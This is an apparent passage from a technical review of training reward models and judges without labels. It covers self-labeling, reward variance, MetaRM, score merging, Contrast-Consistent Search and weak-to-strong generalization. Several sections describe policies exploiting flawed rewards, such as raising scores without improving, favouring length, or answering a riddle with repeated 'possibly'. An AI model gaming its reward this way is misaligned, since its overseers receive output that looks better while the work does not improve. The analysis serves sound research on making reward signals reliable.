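Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, call the spread of labeling errors from round to round a main challenge of self-training. Their reward model writes an explanation before its verdict. It trains first on a million labeled pairs, then for three rounds on new unlabeled data from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. In each round, the model judges each of 750,000 examples several times and takes the majority verdict. The researchers remove badly formatted or overlong examples and keep the 500,000 with the most confident verdicts.

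A majority vote corrects verdicts that vary by chance from one run to the next, but not a preference for length that appears in every run. The confidence filter can't correct that preference either, and its best setting is hard to know in advance. Keeping 500,000 examples per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000, but finding that out required labeled benchmarks.

The explanations seem to matter more than the extra labels. On RM-Bench, the full model's accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for a similar model trained only on the same labeled pairs. A version that trained on self-labeled data without explanations scored 80.4%, so the new labels added little by themselves.

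Those explanations draw on human knowledge, because they come from a separate model that Wang and colleagues trained on 40,500 comparisons with written human feedback. The model is given a verdict and explains why it is right, so a wrong verdict also gets a fluent argument in its favor. The researchers sample four explanations and keep the one most specific to the pair, but this doesn't check whether the verdict is correct.

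Still, the finished reward model was more useful for training a policy. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model, the policy trained with it had a length-adjusted win rate of 13.8%, compared with 10.2% for a policy trained with the comparison model from RM-Bench. The adjustment makes it less likely that the improvement came from longer answers alone.

### Labeling one response at a time

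*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses unlabeled data with only one response per prompt to train personalized reward models, which predict what a particular user will like. Additional data would be valuable because a user may have labeled only a few dozen comparisons.

A reward model's scores for different prompts aren't comparable, which is a problem when labeling single responses but not when ranking pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model scores two responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and two responses to another prompt 1 and 0, and ranks both pairs correctly. The worse response to the first prompt still scores far above the better response to the second, so any single cutoff for "good" would mislabel at least one of the four.

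Xu and colleagues put scores from different prompts on a common scale by penalizing the squared average of the two scores in each labeled pair. In the example, this pulls both pairs toward 0.5 and −0.5. They then use each user's labeled comparisons to estimate how often a response with a given score was preferred. They treat a response as a positive example if this estimate is above a threshold, treat it as a negative example if the estimate is below one minus that threshold, and discard it otherwise. The confidence therefore comes from human choices as well as the model's own output.

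The penalty was tested with and without self-labeled responses on two datasets, each in two settings. Without the penalty, adding self-labeled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users whose comparisons were in the main training set. With the penalty, the gain from adding them was 0.5 to 1.8 points for those users and 0 to 0.6 points for new users.

The benefit also depended on which models wrote the unlabeled responses. In an experiment with 20% of the training labels deliberately flipped, self-labeled responses added 3.2 points when the same language models had written both the labeled and unlabeled data, but only 0.7 points when two other models had written all the unlabeled responses. A policy that changes during reinforcement learning could create a similar mismatch between labeled and unlabeled responses, although this experiment didn't test that.

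The threshold made little difference here, unlike the amount of data kept in *GRAM-R²*. On one dataset, accuracy varied by only 0.3 points across thresholds from 0.5, which keeps nearly everything, to 0.9. Xu and colleagues warn that the filter can overrepresent easy responses, and they recommend checking the accuracy of the new labels separately for different groups.

### Labels that come from how a pair was made

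Confirmation bias arises because the label depends on the reward model's own verdict. A developer can avoid this by deciding which response should win before any model judges the pair, as in the web-page method from the first section.

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web text into chunks and split each chunk into an opening and a continuation. In a batch of 32 chunks, every opening has one real continuation and 31 mismatched ones, and the ordinary loss trains the model to score the real one higher. After training on 11 million tokens, a model built on Llama-3.2-3B scored up to 7.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the same network with an untrained scoring layer. It gained 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, which the training text didn't target.

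These labels carry outside information but are weak evidence of quality. Fan and colleagues warn that noisy labels can lead to overconfident score gaps that amplify spurious correlations, so they add a penalty on large scores, which is nearly the opposite of sharpening.

The penalty mattered most when the reward model was used to pick one of several solutions to a mathematics problem. With the penalty, accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew and then leveled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small number of solutions and eventually fell below that of a random choice. Accuracy probably fell because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad solution that the model mistakenly gives a very high score.

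Fan and colleagues also trained policies with a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B. One policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 26.8% to 42.0%. But it reached 39.9% when the rewards came from the same network with an untrained scoring layer, so only about two of the 15 points can be attributed to what the reward model learned from web text.

Another way to know the correct label is to damage a response on purpose. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, learns to judge answers about pictures. For open-ended questions, the model describes an image and then rewrites the description to include errors, such as wrong colors or numbers, so the original should be the better of the two.

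For questions with short answers, the model instead answers each one 16 times, and the most common answer is labeled the better response if it appears at least five times. This is still a pseudo-label, because the model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer.

For both kinds of question, the judge then compares the two responses in both orders and explains its verdicts. Lin and colleagues train it only on explanations that lead to the expected winner both times. This guards against a preference for the response shown first, but it also leaves the judge uncorrected on pairs it consistently gets wrong. The share of data that passed this filter grew from 19% to 43% over four rounds.

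The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for such judges, rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, with a dip in the third round. Majority answers worked better than the datasets' correct answers in the two categories where the researchers compared them, partly because more of the majority-answer data passed the filter. Lin and colleagues also found that a judge can pick the correct answer for a poor reason. In one case, the judge justified its choice by the response's style and missed a transcription error in it.

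### Cues left by the construction

A reward model can learn to recognize how the researchers built a pair without learning much about quality. Mismatched web text may differ from the opening in topic, notation or formatting, so the model can reject it without following the mathematics. The real continuation also counts as the better one when the page contains a mistake. A reward model trained this way could learn to favor a wrong proof that continues consistently over a correct one that changes direction.

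When Fan and colleagues split the text only between sentences, scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 points when they allowed cuts anywhere. They attribute the difference to harder comparisons, since cutting anywhere leaves more mismatched continuations from the same document in a batch. But cutting mid-sentence also adds a grammatical clue, because the real continuation completes the sentence and most others do not.

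A judge can also sometimes detect damaged responses from the text alone. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a description of glass buildings reflecting sunlight is changed to say that brick buildings "absorb the evening moonlight," a phrase a judge could reject without looking at the picture. To limit such clues, the researchers tell the model to preserve the style, structure and length of the text it alters. A simple check would be to hide the image and see whether the judge still picks the undamaged description more often than chance.

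The undamaged description may also contain errors, and an alteration could correct one by accident. A judge trained on invented errors may not recognize other kinds. On one set of image captions with more varied pictures, accuracy fell from 58% to 52% over the four rounds. On safety questions it rose from 31.7% to 32.9%, and Lin and colleagues point out that they had created no training pairs with harmful content.

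## Widening reward gaps between unlabeled responses

When a reward model trains on its own predictions, the gaps between its scores usually widen as a side effect. Some researchers want wider gaps because a policy learns slowly when all its responses get nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

### Why small gaps slow a policy down

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure the spread of scores by the reward variance. Suppose the policy writes two independent responses to the same prompt, and m is the gap between their scores. The reward variance for that prompt is

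½ × average of m².

Only responses that the policy is likely to write matter much here. A reward model could score excellent essays ten points above terrible ones, but its rewards would still have almost no variance if the policy wrote only middling essays that all scored about the same.

Policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this kind of training, make a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average. If nearly every response scores close to the average, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is then at least proportional to

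V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. The bound applies to the true quality of the responses as well as to the reward model's own scores. Dividing every score by ten, for example, cuts V by a factor of 100 and makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model can have any variance, however small. The paper proves that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. Training can be much faster with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it scores one good response far above all the others. This comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response.

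The experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment, so the researchers had a "true" reward for every response. They trained five reward models on pairs of responses that ArmoRM had labeled. The share of pairs written by the policy, a version of Pythia-2.8B, ranged from none to all, and the rest came from a public dataset. They made another reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table omits two of the five trained models. All variances are on a common scale.

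| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, gaps shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The model with shrunken gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, not counting the true reward, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

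These results show that very small gaps can hold a policy back, but they are weaker evidence for widening gaps without labels. The five trained models ranked in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, and labels on those responses increased both. The trained models' advantage also didn't last. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner than under direct training on the true reward, and could start to fall.

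A test with four public reward models separated variance from accuracy more clearly. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested, and the policies learned to raise its score the most. But because it was inaccurate, their true reward did not rise correspondingly.

### More variance without more information

Other researchers have taken the theorem as a reason to train for variance directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost function, which penalizes unsafe behavior, with a loss that encourages the costs to vary. The paper justifies this by showing that more variance raises an upper bound on the size of the policy gradient. A higher bound allows a larger gradient but doesn't guarantee one, and it doesn't determine whether the gradient points toward safer behavior.

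*ReDit* (2025) increases reward variance by adding random noise. The noise makes a perfect reward function less accurate, yet the paper reports faster and more stable training. Noise contains no information about quality, so a benefit from extra variance is not evidence that the evaluator's judgment has improved.

Random noise in the rewards is also safer than a learned preference, because it averages out and the policy can't learn to exploit it. If a reward model favors longer responses, wider reward gaps will make the policy pick up that preference sooner.

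A developer can also increase reward variance without changing the evaluator's verdicts, by choosing different prompts. *MMR1* (2025) favors prompts on which the policy's responses get varied rewards. It proves that the expected improvement from a simple policy gradient step has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. If each answer is right or wrong and the policy solves a problem with probability r, the variance is r(1 − r), which is largest when the policy succeeds half the time. With a learned reward model, though, selecting prompts for high variance might favor those on which the scores differ for a bad reason.

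### How MetaRM works

MetaRM, the method of Dou and colleagues, predates the variance theorem and starts from a different observation. As a policy trains, the score gaps between its responses shrink. MetaRM tries to restore them without collecting new labels. For k responses to one prompt, it measures the spread of scores by

J = (2/k²) × sum of sigmoid(|rᵢ − rⱼ|) over all pairs i < j.

This is the gap-maximization objective from earlier, which pushes hardest on near-ties. Each training step has four parts:

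1. Sample responses from the current policy and compute J.
2. Move the reward model's weights θ a small distance in the direction that raises J, which gives temporary weights θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary labeled loss L at θ′, using human-labeled pairs from the original dataset.
4. Discard θ′ and apply that gradient to the original weights: θ_new = θ − α∇L(θ′).

The labeled loss limits the widening step's influence because that step is only temporary. The unlabeled responses determine where MetaRM computes the labeled loss's gradient, but they never update the stored weights on their own. This makes MetaRM much less risky than training on J alone.

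For a small step η, the loss at the temporary weights is approximately

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η ∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ).

Dou and colleagues interpret the dot product as a way of reweighting the labeled pairs, so that a pair counts for more if learning from it would also widen the gaps between the new responses, and for less otherwise.

For a judge whose score is a weighted sum of features, however, the reweighting goes the other way. The toy judge from earlier gives 0.5 for each point of correctness and 0.6 for each hundred words. If the policy writes two equally correct responses, one of them 250 words longer, a widening step with η = 1 raises the weight on length from 0.60 to 0.97, ignoring the constant in front of J. The table shows how hard the labeled loss then pushes on two labeled pairs. In both, the preferred response is one point more correct.

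| Labeled pair | Push at the original weights | Push at the temporary weights |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response is 100 words shorter | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Preferred response is 100 words longer | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The widening step made the judge more wrong about the pair with the shorter preferred response, so that pair now counts for more. It widened the other pair's gap in the correct direction, which leaves less loss, so that pair counts for less. Overall, the labels now lower the weight on length by 0.43α instead of 0.28α. For this judge, MetaRM protects against harmful widening more than it widens gaps.

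In a neural network, another term appears because the gradients change as the weights change. That term does favor agreement between fitting the labels and widening the gaps, so the explanation by Dou and colleagues may be partly right. Which effect is larger depends on the network.

The protection also depends on the labeled pairs. If the preferred response were longer in every labeled pair, the weight on length would still rise, but more slowly.

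### What the MetaRM experiments measured

Dou and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. In each round, they retrained the reward model with MetaRM, using the original human labels and new responses from the policy, and then trained the policy further. GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model on 100 test prompts. The table shows the percentage of wins; the rest were ties or losses.

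| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
| Harmless dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Summaries | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

Human raters found a similar pattern. The win rate on summaries peaked at 77% in the fourth round, then fell to 69%. With only 100 prompts, a drop of five or six points could easily be chance. But win rates fell in the last round on all three tasks and with both kinds of rater, so the decline may be real.

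The decline didn't show in the reward model's scores, which kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training while the policy's perplexity, a measure of how predictable its text is, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be unreliable in later rounds and that they needed GPT-4 or human raters to decide when to stop training.

The best round also beat ordinary RLHF. On helpful dialogue, GPT-4 preferred MetaRM's policy on 65% of prompts and the ordinary policy on 5%, and on summaries the figures were 62% and 31%. However, MetaRM's policy appears to have had three or four rounds of training and the ordinary policy only one. Isolating the effect of the widening step would require the same number of rounds with a reward model retrained only on the labels.

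Accuracy on validation pairs from the original preference data was about the same with and without MetaRM. On pairs of responses from the new distribution, most gaps between the ordinary reward model's scores were below 0.2 on a scale from zero to one, while MetaRM's gaps were more spread out. The researchers say this shows that MetaRM distinguishes responses better, but the measurement doesn't account for which response in each pair was better. A reward model that had started to rank by length could produce the same wider distribution. The main evidence that the changes helped is therefore indirect and comes from the policy's win rates.

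### When a small gap is correct

MetaRM assumes that a reward model is failing when the gaps between its scores shrink. To show the problem, Dou and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of training and found that the score differences varied less and less. But this would also happen if the reward model were working well and the policy's responses had become more similar in quality.

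A perfect checker shows the same pattern. If it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward variance falls from 0.25 when the policy solves half the problems to 0.048 when the policy solves 95%, even though the checker is equally accurate in both cases.

A policy can also settle on one response before it finds the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that can write an excellent response worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8, or bad ones worth −1. If the mediocre response is much more likely at the start, training on the true reward initially makes the policy write it almost every time. Once the policy writes the mediocre response 99% of the time and the excellent one 1% of the time, the reward variance is only about 0.0004, so the policy can remain stuck there for a very long time even though the reward is correct.

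Shang and colleagues prove that giving a mediocre response the lowest possible reward can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time. They also prove that scoring a response too high can do harm. If a bad but common response gets a middling score, the policy may stall on it, even though the best response still has the highest score. Widening the gap therefore helps if it lowers the mediocre response relative to the excellent one and hurts if it raises a bad response above the others, but the scores alone don't show which is happening.

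Some near-ties also reflect human judgment. In their 2024 report on reward modeling, which includes an early version of MetaRM, Wang and colleagues averaged the score gaps of ten reward models on human-labeled pairs. On the 500 validation pairs with the largest gaps in favor of the human choice, GPT-4 agreed with the human label 95.6% of the time. On pairs with gaps near zero, it agreed only 54.4% of the time. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap was 0.003, which seems about right. GPT-4 can make mistakes, so some of these pairs may be hard to judge rather than tied, but many probably have no strong preference to recover.

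A small gap can also mean that people disagree. If 55% of annotators prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model represents this with a gap of 0.20. Widening it to 1.5 would imply that 82% prefer that response. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. They train a reward model that predicts an average score and a variance for each response.

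Comparisons alone can't determine the averages and standard deviations, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So even labeled comparisons don't fully determine how far apart the scores should be, and unlabeled responses contain even less information about that distance. Fang and colleagues set the scale with two extra labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one.

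### Perfect rankings that separate equal responses

Most reward-model benchmarks assume that one response is better than the others, so they don't penalize a reward model for scoring equally good responses differently. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) addresses this with a subset called Ties, which has 102 prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow," that each have several equally valid answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise, training might reward the policy more for settling on one correct answer than for avoiding wrong ones.

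*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this ability into two measures. A tolerance ε sets how large a score gap must be to count.

- **Discriminative ability** is the share of pairs with a better response on which that response wins by more than ε.
- **Specificity** is the share of equally good pairs on which the gap is at most ε. An evaluator with low specificity is oversensitive.

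Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019." The table shows some scores from Skywork V1, a popular reward model.

| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 |

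With a tolerance of 3, the reward model's discriminative ability is 83.3%, but its specificity is only 25%. Cabal and Farah won the men's doubles together, yet the reward gap of 3.9 between them corresponds to a 98% preference for Cabal. Djokovic and Farah are both correct answers, but the gap between them is 18, almost seven times the gap between Farah and Hingis, an incorrect answer.

Oversensitivity can occur even when every ranking is right. Viswanathan and colleagues model a reward as

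r = s·u + d + η.

Here u is a whole-number quality level, s is the distance between levels, and d is a constant. The last term, η, is a bias that varies evenly between −s/2 and s/2 from one response to another. This bias is too small to lift a response above one from a better level, so the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly. But two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. If ε is measured in units of s, then for neighboring levels

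discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = ε(2 − ε).

At a tolerance of 0.1, discriminative ability is 99.5% but specificity is only 19%. No tolerance raises the average of the two above 5/6.

Under the same formulas, a tolerance of half the distance between levels gives a discriminative ability of 87.5% and a specificity of 75%. If a developer widens every gap by tripling all the scores but keeps the tolerance fixed, discriminative ability rises to 98.6% and specificity falls to 31%. A benchmark without ties would show only the rise in discriminative ability.

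### Merging similar scores

If there are only two quality levels, a threshold halfway between them gives every response above it a 1 and every response below it a 0, which makes both measures 100%. In practice, nobody knows where the levels are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them from the reward model's uncertainty.

The method runs the reward model four times on each response, each time randomly switching off about 2% of the model's internal units (dropout). The variation among the four scores gives a rough estimate of the model's uncertainty. The method uses this estimate to calculate the probability that two responses' true scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. It groups responses together only if this probability is high for every pair in the group. Each response's new reward is the rank of its group.

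The procedure needs no further training of the reward model, but it uses a few labels. For each reward model, the researchers used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and the required probability. They had sorted the responses to these prompts into groups of equally good responses. The table shows the results on Ties, with a tolerance of 10% of the spread of each prompt's scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability before | After | Specificity before | After |
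|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

The drop is larger on the benchmark's own measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one. Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5% on that measure, because one tie between a correct and an incorrect answer fails the whole prompt. The new specificity measure also treats all incorrect answers as equally bad, so it may count some real differences between them as oversensitivity.

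Merging also can't correct a large mistake. For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10. Djokovic and Farah are 18 points apart, so the method would keep them in separate groups. It might well group Farah with Sock, a wrong answer only half a point away.

The training experiments test whether the tradeoff is worthwhile. In one, Viswanathan and colleagues deliberately trained a reward model to favor hedging. Most of its training pairs rewarded following instructions, but 10% or 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly." A policy trained on the raw scores improved at the task and then got worse, and the decline was largest with the 20% mixture. It eventually answered a riddle with strings of "possibly." A policy trained on the merged scores hedged less and kept its accuracy.

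They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four public reward models, at two strengths of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point. The table shows accuracy on competition mathematics problems, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 47.2%.

| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw scores | Weak penalty, merged | Strong penalty, raw scores | Strong penalty, merged |
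|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Across these and two other benchmarks, merging gave a clear improvement in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses. But the drop from 51.6% to 33.4% with Skywork V2 missed significance only because the three runs varied so much. In one of them, the model answered the example questions in the prompt instead of the real one. Some runs with raw scores failed the same way, so merging may not be the cause, and three runs are too few to tell how often this happens.

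Shang and colleagues found a related advantage of coarser rewards. They trained a small model to follow two instructions at once and gave it half a point for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

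### Which gaps should be wider

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the source of the variance matters more than its amount. Variance across quality levels helps the policy learn to write better responses, while variance within a level leads it to optimize for differences that don't matter. In their model with two quality levels, the total variance is the sum of these two parts. If a policy answers correctly with probability r, the variance across levels is s²r(1 − r) and the variance within levels is s²/12.

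| Correct answers | Variance across levels | Variance within levels | Share of variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 s² | 0.083 s² | 75% |
| 80% | 0.160 s² | 0.083 s² | 66% |
| 95% | 0.048 s² | 0.083 s² | 36% |
| 99% | 0.010 s² | 0.083 s² | 11% |

The reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly in all four rows. However, as the policy improves, the total variance shrinks and a smaller share of it reflects quality. MetaRM's premise implies that the gaps should be widened in this situation, but most of the remaining gaps are between equally good responses. Multiplying the scores would increase both kinds of variance by the same factor, so the share that reflects quality would not change.

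Some training algorithms already widen these gaps. GRPO, the algorithm used in the merging experiments, compares a group of responses to the same prompt and usually divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. If a policy is right 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain only correct answers. In those groups, the division turns small, meaningless score differences into full-sized rewards. Merging the scores can prevent this by giving all eight responses the same reward.

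The distinction also helps explain the results of Razin and colleagues. All five of their trained reward models spread out the policy's responses more than the true reward did. The one with the most variance ranked 66% of pairs correctly. If its scores and the true rewards were jointly normal, that accuracy would imply a correlation of about 0.48, so true quality would account for only about 23% of the variance in its scores. That was enough for rapid early progress, but the rest of the variance gave the policy many ways to raise its score without improving. The theorem about slow training is still correct, because a policy can't learn from differences in quality that barely affect its reward. But the theorem only sets a minimum for useful variance, so it isn't a reason to widen gaps that don't reflect quality.

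MetaRM's objective widens the reward gap between two responses whether or not one is better. It pushes hardest on pairs with nearly equal rewards, which is how equally good responses should be scored, and only the labeled loss can oppose it. The reported win rates suggest that the labels were sufficient for the first few rounds. To find out whether the wider gaps themselves were useful, the researchers would need to label some of the policy's new responses, including pairs that people consider equally good. They could then check whether the better responses' rewards had risen relative to the worse ones' while the rewards of equally good responses had stayed close together.

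## Judges trained to be consistent and confident

Every objective so far rewards firm verdicts, and a judge can reach those using any feature. Some researchers also require the verdicts to be consistent with each other. For example, a judge shouldn't accept both a statement and its negation, and its verdict on one answer should fit its verdicts on others. They hope that few features besides the truth will meet both requirements.

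### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for what a language model represents as true, even when its output is false. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on the model's activations. It takes yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and completes each one twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No." The language model reads both versions, and the probe converts the activations for each version into a probability that it is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

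consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence term, a probe could get a perfect score by answering 0.5 to everything. The confidence term is also not enough on its own, because a probe can reduce it to zero by calling every version false. The last two rows have the same loss but opposite verdicts, so the loss favors firm answers whether or not they are correct.

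If the two probabilities are exactly consistent, the confidence term equals (1 − q)², where q is the probability of the favored answer. Its gradient with respect to the score gap then has magnitude 2q(1 − q)². At a tie this is 0.25, the same as for gap maximization, but it shrinks faster as the gap grows, so the confidence term has the most effect on questions where the probe is least certain.

A reward model that scores two responses separately and subtracts one score from the other always satisfies the consistency term in CCS, because its probabilities for the two orders add up to one. CCS would therefore only sharpen the model's predictions.

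A probe could also get a perfect score by using only the last word and labeling every "Yes" version true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" versions.

Across five models and ten datasets with balanced labels, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the activations still contained the better answers.

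The loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true." For the accuracy figures, Burns and colleagues used whichever direction gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so a probe couldn't score below 50%. They describe a way to choose the direction without labels, but didn't use it for these results.

### Arbitrary features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h is perfectly consistent and fully confident, so its loss is zero.

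A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Take any probe and any other classifier, and replace each of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p on the questions where the two disagree. The probe now gives the other classifier's verdicts, and its loss is unchanged. (The proof uses a version of the confidence term that treats high and low probabilities alike, which the original doesn't.)

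The theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute a given property from the activations, and even if one can, training may not find it. The researchers therefore ran experiments on three language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to see what CCS finds in practice. They also tested two simpler methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters.

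In the first experiment, each prompt about a movie review ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead of by sentiment. CCS results varied with the random starting weights, and many CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

The second experiment added to the prompt the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review itself. One model, which had been further trained to follow instructions, showed this clearly only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting whether the word for her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

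In a subtler version, the prompt never gave Alice's view of the text in question. Its examples showed her answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies but stayed accurate on everything else. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answer was still present in the activations, but something else was more prominent. CCS and PCA also agreed more often than expected from their accuracies, even though PCA does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency term has little effect on what CCS finds.

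Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. A language model needs to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they will write, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A judge could therefore pass even a demanding consistency test by reporting what a typical annotator would say.

### Confidence as a counterweight to weak labels

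Confidence can also help a model resist bad labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies how well a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. It measures success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that is 75% accurate has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

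A strong student can fail by copying its supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, the paper adds an auxiliary confidence loss. Let f be the student's probability, w the supervisor's, and v the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy(f, w) + α × cross-entropy(f, v).

This is the same as training the student toward the mixed target (1 − α)w + αv. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6. Ordinary training pulls the student down toward 0.3. With w = 0.3, v = 1 and α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the student up from 0.6, further from the supervisor's 0.3.

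Whenever α is above one half, the target favors the student's answer however certain the supervisor is, so an example's label cannot by itself overturn the student's answer. This reinforces the student's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The student still learns from the labels first, because α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training. The method also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "true," which guards against giving every example the same answer.

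**Language tasks.** The researchers tested the loss on 22 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-4 family. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mostly because they copied fewer mistakes. The loss was slightly harmful for small students and didn't help on some datasets.

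Those datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples. Simpler losses that only push predictions away from 0.5 usually did worse, and they failed when one answer was much more common than the other or when the researchers left out the half-and-half threshold. Many of the tasks may also resemble pretraining material, so the students probably already had a good deal of relevant knowledge. An overconfident student with less knowledge would gain less from relying on its own predictions.

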